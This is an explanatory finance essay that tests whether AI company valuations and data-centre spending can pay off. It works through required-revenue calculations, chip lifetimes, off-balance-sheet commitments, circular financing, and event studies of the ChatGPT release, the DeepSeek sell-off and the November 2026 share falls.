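Investors in this company agree with sceptics that it will probably disappoint them, because they have a nine in ten chance of losing about three-quarters of their money. Its price of $3.9 trillion is still correct because it matches the average outcome. The same price would be correct for a company certain to be worth that much, or for one with an even chance of being worth $7.8 trillion or nothing. Even if a high price shows that investors expect high profits on average, they may not think high profits are likely.

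It also matters whether the companies' fortunes are tied together. Imagine ten companies with these same odds. If exactly one of them is going to win the market, the ten together are certain to be worth $39 trillion, and someone who owns them all gets a fair return even though nine disappoint. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough, there is a 90% chance that they are worth only $10 trillion in total. Investors who care only about averages would pay $3.9 trillion for each company in both cases. (Options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, give some information about the range of outcomes that traders expect, but most expire within two or three years.)

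Uncertainty about how fast a company will grow can raise its share price, because growth compounds. If a company's profits are certain to grow by 10% a year, they will be 2.59 times as large after ten years. If they are equally likely to grow by nothing or by 20% a year, the average growth rate is the same, but profits will be either unchanged or 6.19 times as large, which averages out at 3.60 times. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi (2006) used this effect to answer "not necessarily" to the question in their paper's title, *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*

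This works only when the uncertainty is about the long-run growth rate. If profits had an equal chance of growing by 0% or 20% each year, independent of other years, good and bad years would largely offset each other, and average profits after ten years would again be 2.59 times their starting level.

Pástor and Veronesi found that the uncertainty about long-run growth needed to explain Nasdaq prices at their peak was high but plausible. The same uncertainty could also account for the shares' large price swings, which is a useful check because investors who don't know a company's long-run growth rate should react strongly to each piece of news. But they chose the amount of uncertainty that would match the prices, so their result shows that sensible investors could have paid those prices but leaves open whether the actual buyers were sensible. Reasonable people's forecasts of long-run growth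 from AI differ widely, so the argument considerably weakens the complaint that AI share prices are absurd compared with current profits.

### What the spending has to earn

A second calculation ignores share prices and starts from the equipment. It bears directly on whether the spending earns the companies more than their cost of capital. Suppose that:

- the industry spends $700 billion every year, a little less than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026;
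- everything it buys works for five years and is then worthless;
- the owners require 10% a year;
- each year's purchases bring in the same amount of cash in each of the five years, starting a year after purchase;
- 60 cents of every dollar of revenue remain after electricity, staff and other running costs;
- there are no taxes.

Each year's purchases must then bring in

$700 billion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−5) ≈ $185 billion a year

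After five years of this spending, companies have five years' purchases in use at once. Each year's purchases need to generate about $185 billion a year in cash, so together they need to generate about $923 billion a year. Of this, $700 billion pays for the equipment and $223 billion is the return. At a cash margin of 60%, customers have to pay about $1.5 trillion a year.

The margin is the weakest of these assumptions. At a 40% margin, the required revenue is $2.3 trillion. Competition could easily lower the margin. *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the ECB names cheaper AI models and worries about financing as two things that could upset current earnings expectations.

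Spending is also unlikely to stop at $700 billion. The credit rating agency S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to spend more than $7 trillion between 2025 and 2030, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026). In a Goldman Sachs model cited by Wang and Chen, AI-related capital expenditure rises from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Under the same assumptions as before, if spending levelled off there, it would have to generate about $2.1 trillion of cash and $3.5 trillion of revenue a year.

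### Published estimates, and revenue so far

Other estimates of the revenue AI needs range from $160 billion to $2 trillion a year. Much of the spread is because some estimates cover a single year's spending and others cover several years.

The investor Harris Kupperman produced a widely circulated low estimate of the revenue needed to justify AI spending. *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?*, by Landoni and Wang, explains his calculation. He took $400 billion of spending in 2025 and assumed that the assets last ten years, which makes the cost $40 billion a year. At a 25% margin, companies need $160 billion of revenue a year to break even, and between $400 billion and $500 billion for a "solid return". These figures cover only one year's purchases, so several years of similar spending would push the total into the trillions.

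The jump from $160 billion to $400 billion or more is reasonable only if the assets wear out quickly. On Kupperman's own assumptions, which include a ten-year asset life, revenue of about $260 billion a year would give a 10% return and $400 billion would give about 21%, so the higher range is much too demanding. But Landoni and Wang consider ten years a generous life for these assets. If the assets last five years, a 10% return requires about $420 billion of revenue a year, which is within the higher range.

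In November 2025, analysts at the bank JPMorgan estimated that AI companies would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn 10% on investment through 2030. That figure seems low. According to Landoni and Wang, the bank was projecting $5 trillion of spending over five years, and a 10% return on that is $500 billion a year. If the estimate covers all that spending, only $150 billion a year remains for electricity, staff and new chips. The consultancy Bain & Company's *Global Technology Report 2025* put the required revenue at $2 trillion a year by 2030. Bain expected the industry to need $500 billion of capital expenditure a year, and multiplied this by the roughly $4 of revenue a cloud company needs to sustain each dollar of such spending.

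| Estimate | Spending covered | Main assumptions | Revenue needed per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kupperman, break-even | $400 billion, once | Ten-year life, 25% margin, no return | $160 billion |
| Kupperman, solid return | $400 billion, once | 25% margin | $400–500 billion |
| JPMorgan | Investment through 2030 | 10% return | $650 billion |
| The worked example above | $700 billion every year | Five-year life, 60% margin, 10% return | $1.5 trillion |
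| Bain | $500 billion every year | Spending is a quarter of revenue | $2 trillion |

Central banks have been vaguer. The ECB writes that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" but does not say how much revenue would meet them.

Actual AI revenue is much smaller than the larger figures. Landoni and Wang put it at $15 billion to $20 billion when Kupperman made his calculation. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI alone was taking in about $50 billion a year. That is a thirtieth of the $1.5 trillion in the worked example, but the example describes an industry that has been spending at full rate for five years. A fairer near-term comparison counts only the $400 billion spent in 2025 and the $700 billion for 2026. On the same assumptions, those purchases need to bring in about $290 billion of cash in 2027, which requires about $480 billion of revenue.

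Companies could accept earning less in 2027 and expect to earn more later. That is normal for most investments, but these assets lose value fast, and a chip that earns little in its first two years has only three left to make up for it.

There is no reliable total for AI revenue. Adding up the companies' own figures counts some money twice, because OpenAI passes part of what its customers pay on to the cloud companies. It also misses some gains. When Meta uses AI to choose advertisements better, for example, the gain appears as advertising revenue. *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) points out that rating analysts typically see a great deal of non-public information, yet S&P reports that the six companies don't quantify their returns on AI. S&P therefore assumes that the investment will work out. The companies' high credit ratings rest partly on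 that assumption, so they aren't fully independent evidence that AI spending will pay off.

The required growth is fast but not unheard of. If total AI revenue were $100 billion in 2026, it would have to grow by 72% a year to reach $1.5 trillion in five years. If it were $200 billion, it would have to grow by 50% a year. Both starting figures are illustrative guesses. AI revenue has recently grown faster than that, but few industries have kept up such a pace for five years from so large a base.

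### How long the chips last

The five-year life in the worked example is disputed. Landoni and Wang report estimates from three to six years for the chips that run AI. From the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the big cloud companies were depreciating their chips over too many years. By his estimate, this would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and so overstate their profits. He argued that Nvidia releases much better chips every year or two, which makes older ones uneconomic to run long before they break. Others argue that old chips can move to less demanding work. CoreWeave's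 chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the same month that customers had fully booked the company's A100 chips, a model released in 2020. This is evidence that old chips stay in demand during a shortage, but it is much weaker evidence of what five-year-old chips will earn if the industry overbuilds, since customers with a choice will rent newer ones.

The useful life a company assumes for its equipment in its accounts affects its reported profit but not its cash, so assuming too long a life can mislead investors who value its shares at a multiple of that profit. How soon the company has to buy replacements does affect its cash.

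If chips last three years instead of five, the cash needed in the worked example falls from $923 billion to $844 billion, because a company that spends a fixed sum each year on shorter-lived chips owns fewer of them at any one time. The cost of a shorter life is easier to see when the amount of equipment is held fixed. Five years of purchases at $700 billion a year add up to $3.5 trillion of equipment, and the table shows the cash needed to maintain it and earn 10%.

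| Life of the equipment | Spending needed each year | Cash needed each year | Revenue at a 60% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three years | $1.17 trillion | $1.41 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Five years | $700 billion | $923 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Six years | $583 billion | $804 billion | $1.3 trillion |

The two ends of the disputed range differ by about $1 trillion of revenue a year. The actual gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the progress that makes old chips obsolete also makes the same amount of computing cheaper, so replacing the chips would cost less than buying them did.

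### Debt, commitments and circular sales

Example calculations like the one for the $4 trillion company assume that all the cash goes to shareholders. But lenders must be paid first, and the AI companies now borrow heavily. Using figures for 2025, Landoni and Wang described the boom as largely equity-financed, meaning that the companies paid with their own profits and shareholders' money. That changed in 2026. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026) summarises the ECB's November findings that most hyperscalers' free cash flow had turned negative and that hyperscalers had issued more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market since January. *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026) reports that five companies had doubled their debt to $350 billion by July.

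The larger sums don't appear on balance sheets. A hyperscaler can sign a contract to use a data centre that someone else owns, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which is 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, works this way. Under American accounting rules, a company doesn't record a lease until it starts using the asset. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the ECB counted more than $4 trillion of such off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, well above what the companies recorded as liabilities. The count covered Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic. A day earlier, the US Federal Reserve had published a count of more than $3 trillion for seven companies, using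 a different method. The Fed's total includes leases that haven't started and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity.

It would be a mistake to treat the $4 trillion as ordinary debt that the industry owes to outsiders. If Anthropic promises to rent computing power from Amazon, the promise is an obligation for Anthropic and future revenue for Amazon, and both are in the sample. An analyst who already deducts future rent as a running cost also shouldn't deduct it again as debt. But real debt does raise the bar. If the $4 trillion company also owed $500 billion, the business would have to support $4.5 trillion of claims, and at the same 9% it would need about $533 billion in year 11. (Debt usually costs less than 9%, so the true figure is a bit lower.)

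The commitments also make the bad outcomes worse. If demand disappoints, a company that buys chips with its own cash can stop buying, but one with long contracts has to keep paying. The ECB expects that the debt behind the build-out would then gradually move onto the companies' balance sheets. It also notes that much of the borrowing lasts longer than the chips it pays for. A company that takes out a ten-year loan to buy chips that last five years has to repay part of the loan from the earnings of the chips that replace them.

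Bond prices offer a rough check on those bad outcomes, because a lender receives the same interest whether the borrower does well or extremely well. In the example with a 10% chance of $30 trillion, a lender would care mainly about whether the company could repay if it were worth $1 trillion. Colliander reports that investors have begun to demand a higher yield from hyperscalers than from other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-dated bonds. The ECB thinks investors may consider the ratings too generous, according to Colliander. In a letter to members of the European Parliament, Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, instead attributes the companies' higher borrowing costs to the quantity of bonds they have issued. Under either explanation, the yields are weak evidence about AI on its own, because Alphabet or Meta could repay the bonds from advertising revenue.

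Circular financing also makes revenue harder to interpret. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a model developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips, and those chips cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit before other costs. In cash terms, it has spent $3 billion on manufacturing and received a stake in its customer. This may be an excellent deal if the model developer succeeds. But if investors value the chip maker at 20 times its profits, they will add $140 billion to its market value for a sale it funded itself.

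According to Lichtenberg, the ECB's analysis finds that such deals inflate the expected revenue of both sides. It also notes that part of the "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon comes from marking up their stakes in Anthropic. So when Anthropic's valuation rises, Alphabet and Amazon report higher profits, and their shares look cheaper relative to those profits. An investor who cites those profits to defend AI share prices is using one AI valuation to support another.

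The model developers do use the chips, and their own customers pay for the results, so none of this shows that the demand is fake. But Nvidia's profits and OpenAI's prospects aren't independent evidence, because some of those profits depend on investors being willing to keep funding Nvidia's customers.

### Companies that own more than AI

The premise that the price of an AI-exposed share depends mainly on profits from AI is doubtful for most of the largest spenders. Alphabet sells search advertising, Amazon runs shops and Microsoft sells office software, and these businesses were worth trillions of dollars before the AI boom began.

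To find out what investors think of a company's AI spending, an analyst would have to subtract the value of its older business from the total value of its shares. Suppose the shares are worth $2.2 trillion, the older business will produce $120 billion of free cash flow next year, and investors require a 9% annual return. If they expect that cash flow to grow by 4% a year forever, the older business is worth $120 billion / (0.09 - 0.04), or $2.4 trillion. The AI spending then has an implied value of minus $200 billion, which means investors think the company is wasting their money. If they expect growth of 3%, the older business is worth $2 trillion and the AI spending is worth plus $200 billion. A difference of one percentage point in the expected growth of advertising or office software can therefore reverse the conclusion about AI.

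Landoni and Wang, who teach at the business school CEIBS, distinguish investors' optimism in pricing AI shares from companies' optimism in building data centres, and point out that either can occur without the other. American shares in general were expensive when they wrote. By their figures, the S&P 500 without the big technology companies traded at an even higher multiple of profits than the whole index, and other countries' markets showed a similar pattern. Enthusiasm for AI can't easily explain the price of shares that have little to do with it. They suggest low real interest rates, plentiful money and moderate inflation as causes of the high prices. The companies building the data centres are also very profitable and mostly well managed, and shortages of power and equipment limit how far they can overbuild. So investors may be paying a high price for these companies despite doubts about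 their AI spending.

The logic holds, but some of the evidence for it is weak. Based on multiples of forecast profits, the big technology companies were usually the more expensive group in 2025, so enthusiasm about AI could explain more of their share prices. It is also harder now to attribute high share prices to low interest rates, because ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5% in early December 2026. And a company's older business isn't always independent of AI. If AI would take customers away from Alphabet's search engine anyway, Alphabet's spending on AI could be worthwhile because it prevents a larger loss, even if the company's value falls.

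Some shares depend more purely on AI, but their prices don't directly measure whether AI investment will pay off. Wang and Chen report that data centres accounted for $75.2 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion revenue in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, or 92%, so its share price depends largely on AI. But Nvidia gets paid when it delivers the chips, so its share price reflects how long investors expect its customers to keep spending. The customers' returns affect the price only because poor returns would eventually end that spending.

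Anthropic comes closer because it sells AI directly to users. According to Colliander, it was due to start trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. But it rents much of its computing power, so its shares could do well while the owners of the data centres earn less than their cost of capital, for instance if a glut made computing power cheap to rent. For the hyperscalers that own most of the equipment, the best available evidence may be how their shares move on the day they announce a change in AI spending, because the value of their older businesses rarely changes much in a day.

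## What share price moves after AI news reveal

When a share price moves within hours of an announcement, the move has far fewer possible explanations than the price itself, because nearly everything the company owns is the same as it was the day before. Event studies, such as the one on the Challenger disaster, use this to try to isolate the effect of a single piece of news. The main difficulty with AI shares is that several pieces of news often arrive at once.

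### How an event study works

The first step is to estimate how a share normally moves. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, uses about 100 trading days for this, ending 20 days before the news so that early rumours don't distort the estimate. Those days give the values of α and β in

normal return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average drift and β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one. The estimated effect is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window, which is the days around the news.

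Suppose a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5, and its abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% a day. On the day of an announcement, the market falls 2% and the share falls 8%. The share's normal return is 1.5 × −2%, or −3%, so its abnormal return is −5%. That is two and a half standard deviations below zero, which is unlikely to be chance. But if investors take ten days to absorb the news, the standard deviation over those days is 2% × √10, or 6.3%, and an effect of 5% could easily be chance.

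A longer window is also more likely to contain other news, and sometimes even one day is too long. Alphabet's October results, for example, contained news about AI spending, cloud revenue and search. An event study can measure the total reaction precisely, but it can't show how much of it each piece of news caused.

Two other problems matter for AI. If investors already expect an announcement, the price moves only by the part that surprises them:

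observed move ≈ (1 − probability investors had given the news) × full effect

If news adds 10% to a company's value and investors already thought it 80% likely, the share price rises by only about 2% when the news arrives, because the price already reflected most of the gain. AI companies also make up so much of the American market that news about AI moves the market too, so subtracting the market's return from a company's return removes part of the news's effect.

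Even with these problems, a change in a share price can be more informative than the price itself. In the earlier example of a $2.2 trillion company, the implied value of its AI spending depended on how fast its older business would grow. Suppose the company announces more data centres and its market value falls that day by $100 billion more than normal movements would explain. The older business is worth about the same as the day before, whichever growth rate is right, so investors apparently think the new data centres will lose money. The fall doesn't show whether the original $2.2 trillion valuation was sensible.

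### ChatGPT's release and the companies that use AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with little warning, so the release is unusually suitable for an event study. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) studied how it changed the value of companies whose employees do work that AI could speed up. They used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT, or software built on it, could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 work tasks. They then used millions of online career profiles to work out how much of each company's work was exposed.

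They sorted companies into five groups by exposure and calculated the return from buying the most exposed group and shorting the least exposed. Over the two weeks after the release, this earned 0.44% a day after adjusting for the market, or almost 5% in total. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns as well lowered the daily return to 0.35%. The result was much the same without technology companies, so the gain didn't come only from a rush into chip and software shares. They found no significant gap in returns between the groups just before or just after the two weeks, and the gain did not reverse in the following three months.

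Share price moves varied a lot around the average. In an earlier version of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that publishing and computing shares gained while finance and transport shares lost. In property and leasing, the more exposed companies did worse than the less exposed ones, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to displace them.

Later data partly support the investors' judgement. More exposed companies reported larger increases in profitability, and analysts raised their earnings forecasts. But much of the gain seems to have come from needing fewer workers. After the release, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average had 8% fewer job postings and 0.6% lower hourly pay. A higher share price overstates the gain to the economy to the extent that shareholders' gains come from employees' losses.

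Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, points out that a measure based on saving time may pick out the tasks where AI replaces people, so the finding that AI replaces workers could partly result from the choice of measure. Dessaint also found it hard to understand why the estimates imply that a company loses value if AI helps only with its workers' secondary tasks. Whelan (2025), in a discussion also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*, asks whether the gain came from higher expected cash flows or from lower discount rates, and recommends studying more events. This last suggestion is probably the most important, because the result comes from only eleven trading days. Those days also included a US inflation report and an interest rate rise by the Federal Reserve, which could have affected the two groups of companies differently.

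Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, do use many events. They measured how closely each company's shares follow growth in the use of AI models, using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. In the five days around a release by a leading developer, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%, or 0.9% after adjustment, though the second figure is only weakly significant. Less advanced releases had smaller effects. (Bond yields may also move around releases, in which case part of the gain could come from discount rates.)

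The most exposed shares also did better in ordinary weeks. From the start of 2024 to April 2026, they beat the least exposed by an average of 0.6% a week, or about 37% a year compounded. Borri and colleagues leave open whether this was a reward for risk or the result of investors repeatedly raising their profit forecasts. The gap seems too large to be mainly a reward for risk, because few investors would demand an extra 37% a year to hold large listed companies. More likely, AI kept turning out better for these companies than investors had expected.

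Both studies are evidence that investors expect AI to raise the profits of companies that use it. Eisfeldt and colleagues looked at such companies, and in the second study, retail shares followed AI use more closely than those of any other industry. Neither study measures the returns on data centres, and the profits of AI's users are closer to the wider gain from AI than to the return for the companies spending on it.

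### The DeepSeek sell-off

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out about $589 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million.

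The timing makes this drop hard to use as an event study. DeepSeek published the training cost in December and released R1 on 20 January, but Nvidia's shares ended that week higher than before the release. A three-day window around either date would have shown no drop. The shares fell only after DeepSeek's app became popular over the weekend, so investors were reacting to other people's attention as well as to the facts.

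The obvious fear was that developers would need fewer chips. Whether they do depends on how much more people use AI as it gets cheaper. If a new method cuts the computing needed for each task by 90%, demand for chips halves if people run five times as many tasks and doubles if they run twenty times as many. Many commentators expected demand to rise as soon as the shares fell, and Nvidia recovered about 9% the next day.

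Anyone who took the fall in Nvidia's share price as a forecast of lower chip sales was badly wrong. The company's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the sell-off. By its latest quarter, revenue had almost tripled, to $115.8 billion, as Croucher reports.

Investors could still have been right to sell. A 17% fall would make sense if they saw a one-in-five chance that the shares would lose 85% of their value and a four-in-five chance that nothing would change. Sales would then usually keep growing, so one good outcome can't show that the odds were wrong, though it does make the pessimistic reading less likely than it looked at the time.

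A different fear was that if a small company could nearly match the leaders, competition would hold down the price of AI, and the companies buying the chips would struggle to earn their money back. Nvidia's later revenue doesn't show whether that fear was justified, because it consists of what those companies spent.

Share buyers who correctly predicted the demand for chips did not necessarily do well, either. Nvidia closed at about $118 on the day of the sell-off and at about $126 on 20 November 2026, after another crash. Its share price rose about 6% in those 22 months, while its quarterly revenue almost tripled.

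### Software shares in February 2026

Software shares fell in February 2026 as AI developers released agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. If a customer's agent can build or replace a program cheaply, the customer has less reason to keep paying for one. On 23 February the selling spread to the wider market, after millions of people had read a report by Citrini Research, a firm that writes about the economy for investors. The report described a hypothetical 2028 in which many highly paid office workers lose their jobs to AI and default on their mortgages, and share prices collapse. Shares in IBM and the software company Datadog fell, while shares in the supermarket chain Kroger and the cleaning products maker Clorox rose.

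The report was a scenario and contained few new facts. In an efficient market, a scenario based on public information shouldn't move prices. One explanation is that investors panicked. Another is that working out the consequences of known facts takes effort, so a new argument can be valuable information even when the facts behind it are old. A third is that investors can learn from a widely read report what other investors are worrying about, which is useful to anyone who plans to sell soon. The price move is equally compatible with all three explanations.

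The report may not have been the cause. The same day, news outlets covered Anthropic's announcement that its AI could modernise programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still depend on. Reuters, which Gong cites, linked IBM's steepest one-day drop since 2000 to this announcement. Gong measured the reaction of three groups: eight companies that earn money from old computer systems, including IBM and Accenture; sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems; and seven large software and cloud companies, whose average return served as the benchmark. The abnormal return on 23 February is Gong's result for 23 to 25 February minus the result for 24 and 25 February.

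| Group | 23–25 February | 24–25 February | 23 February alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies that service old systems | −6.4% | −0.9% | −5.5% |
| Financial companies that use them | −2.6% | +0.3% | −2.9% |

Nearly all of the fall came on the day when investors were reacting to both the COBOL news and the Citrini report. Cheaper modernisation should have saved the financial companies money, as Gong notes, but their shares fell. The Citrini scenario better explains the fall in banks and insurers, because its mass unemployment and mortgage defaults would hurt them badly. For IBM, the COBOL news is at least as good an explanation.

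Gong calls the results exploratory, and they are fragile. Companies that mentioned old technology more often in their official filings did not fall significantly further. The benchmark included Salesforce, Adobe and other software firms that investors also thought AI might displace. If those firms fell because of AI, the table understates how much the other groups lost.

Shares of the companies that service old systems had not recovered by the end of that week, and they barely moved relative to the benchmark after news in early March about AI's effect on jobs. An investor who sells IBM because AI can rewrite COBOL expects AI to work. We don't yet know whether investors were right, because the scenario is set in 2028.

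### The falls of November 2026

In November 2026 AI shares fell steeply while the industry's business news was mostly good. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and it raised its revenue forecast for 2027. Commentators offered at least five explanations for the falls, and the timing helps to distinguish between some of them.

On 4 November, the day after the US midterms, shares had their best post-midterm rally in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). The next day the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, Nvidia 9% and AMD 17%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The usual explanation was that newly elected Democratic governors might pause data centre construction. An event study would therefore find that the election was good for shares if it used a one-day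 window, but bad if it used a two-day window. Investors may have needed a day to think about data centres, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that market coverage did not establish the election as the only cause.

If the election was the cause, the fall is poor evidence that AI is unprofitable. A pause in data centre construction hurts chip makers even if AI is very profitable, and it could help companies whose data centres are already running, since customers would have fewer competitors to choose from.

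On 12 November, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, had resigned amid a personal scandal. His resignation can't explain the fall a week earlier. Nvidia's shares fell another 14% on 20 November, the day Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounting (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and the shares rose 31%.

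Nvidia's shares lost 23% over the week to 20 November, and Monday's 31% rise brought them back almost exactly to where they had been before that week (0.77 × 1.31 ≈ 1.01). The rise was worth about $1 trillion, and Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, attributes it to Huang alone. But the announcement included other news besides his return. Inquisitr's *Nvidia restores Jensen Huang as president and CEO, shares jump 32.7%* (2026) quotes the board as "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor", and reports that senior government officials had given input. Investors may have concluded that Nvidia was in less legal danger than they had feared, so the recovery doesn't show that the whole week's loss was about Huang.

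Other companies' share price moves are more revealing. CoreWeave rose 22% that day and the computer maker Dell rose 21% (24/7 Wall St., *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23*, 2026). Nothing about the demand for AI had changed over the weekend. That morning, the economist Dean Baker had argued in *The AI Bubble* (2026) that the AI economy depended on financing deals Huang had arranged, which a successor might not continue. If investors agreed, CoreWeave's jump reflects how much its value depends on Nvidia's support. Alternatively, short sellers may have rushed to buy back every AI share at once. Neither explanation involves better prospects of selling AI to customers.

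**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve was still raising rates in November. International Business Times' *From Nvidia To Amazon, Tech Giants Face Stunning Reversal* (2026) links the fall on 20 November partly to rising expectations of another rate increase. In the earlier example of a $4 trillion company that pays nothing for ten years, raising the discount rate from 9% to 9.25% lowers the price by about 7%.

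A rise in the discount rate should hurt other shares too, and the falls in the week to 20 November were consistent with that. The Nasdaq lost about 10%, and the Dow Jones index of thirty large companies, which leans less towards technology, lost about 8%. *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发，AI交易雪崩，纳指跌超5%*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports these figures and also blames investors for crowding into the same trades and then selling everything together. But the selling on the Friday was much more concentrated, as chip shares fell 10.7% and the Dow fell 1.9%.

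**Anthropic's share listing.** Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time at $83 each, in the largest such sale ever. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares reached $115.10 and closed about 17% above the offer price. The next day they fell 8.5% to $88.91. Some investors had hoped the listing would revive enthusiasm for AI shares, and Bomey quotes a strategist who called the listing a "sentiment inflection point".

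Yet even after that fall the shares were worth 7% more than the company had sold them for. What fell was the price that the most eager buyers paid on the first afternoon. This is roughly what Miller's argument about pessimists predicts, since hardly anyone could bet against Anthropic before the listing. (What it means that Anthropic chose to sell shares at this point is a separate matter.)

The remaining explanation is that investors lost confidence that data centres would pay for themselves. Nvidia's excellent results are not evidence against this, because its revenue comes from its customers' spending, whether or not that spending pays off. But this explanation is hard to test, because people tend to use it when they have no other news to explain a price move.

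One test compares the companies doing the spending with the rest of the market. The table uses Baker's figures for the week to 20 November, except for Nvidia's, and subtracts the S&P 500's return of −8.6%. This assumes that each share normally moves one for one with the index.

| Company | Return over the week | Return minus the S&P 500's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | −23% | −14 points |
| Meta | −12.6% | −4.0 |
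| Alphabet | −10.3% | −1.7 |
| Microsoft | −7.5% | +1.1 |
| Amazon | −7.4% | +1.2 |

Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest spenders, fell slightly less than the market. If their shares normally move more than the index, as technology shares often do, their falls were smaller still relative to what the market's drop would predict. Microsoft's 7.5% drop in a week is little evidence that investors judged its data centres harshly, because most companies fell about as much. Of the four big spenders, only Meta had a fall that clearly needs its own explanation.

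This comparison would miss the effect of doubts about AI if they caused the whole market to fall, because it subtracts the market's return. That could have happened, since investors may fear that the end of the AI boom would cause a recession. So the test can rule out the idea that investors singled out Microsoft and Amazon that week, but not a general loss of faith in AI.

Share prices kept falling after Huang returned. CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Anthropic fell sharply again on 24 November. The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, lost more than 4% the next day. Nvidia's leadership therefore did not fully explain the falls. But on 4 December, after another bad day, the S&P 500 was still 0.6% higher than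 at the close on 23 November. A few weeks is too short a period to show which of the explanations was right.

### Comparing winners and losers

A fall in AI shares is easier to interpret alongside price moves in the shares of companies that AI would help or harm, because different beliefs about AI should, at least roughly, move these groups in different directions.

| What investors come to believe | Chip makers and cloud companies | Software firms AI may displace | Companies that use AI |
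| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI works and its builders keep the profits | Rise | Fall | Little change |
| AI works, but competition passes the gains to users | Fall | Fall | Rise |
| AI disappoints | Fall | Rise | Fall |
| Investors require higher returns on all shares | Fall | Fall | Fall |

Chip and cloud shares fall in three of the four rows, so those falls alone can't show whether investors think AI will fail or think it will succeed without making its builders rich. The other two columns can show which view investors hold. If the threatened software firms recover while chip makers fall, investors are probably losing faith in the technology. If the software firms keep falling and companies that use AI gain, investors expect the technology to work but someone other than its builders to profit.

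The DeepSeek sell-off looks most like the second row. Nvidia fell, but shares in Apple, Meta and Salesforce rose, and all three companies stood to gain from cheaper models. The fall in software shares in February 2026 fits either of the first two rows, and the rise in supermarket and cleaning-product shares that month suggests that some investors were also preparing for a recession. The February software losses can't be added to the November chip losses as evidence against AI, because the investors who sold software shares thought AI would be powerful enough to destroy existing businesses.

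Subtracting one group's return from another's also removes influences they share. Suppose that in one week a rise in interest rates lowers all share prices by 5%, and disappointing AI news lowers those of cloud companies by another 10% but raises those of threatened software firms by 4%. Cloud shares fall 15%, software shares fall 1%, and the 14-point difference comes entirely from the AI news. This works only if interest rates affect both groups equally, which is rarely quite true.

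Comparing shares within a group can also be useful. According to Baker's figures, Nvidia had lost 32.7% in 2026 by 20 November, and was still about 12% down on the year after a 31% rebound. The index of chip shares ended the month 33% up. Investors who sold Nvidia had evidently not given up on AI chips in general.

Among the companies that own data centres, those that most need to borrow saw their shares fall furthest. By 20 November, Oracle's shares had fallen 48% in 2026 and CoreWeave's 45%. Baker points out that Oracle, unlike the other hyperscalers, has no hugely profitable older business to pay for its data centres, and that its bonds yield as much as those of companies with poor credit ratings. This suggests that investors doubt whether these companies will be paid enough, and soon enough, to cover their debts.

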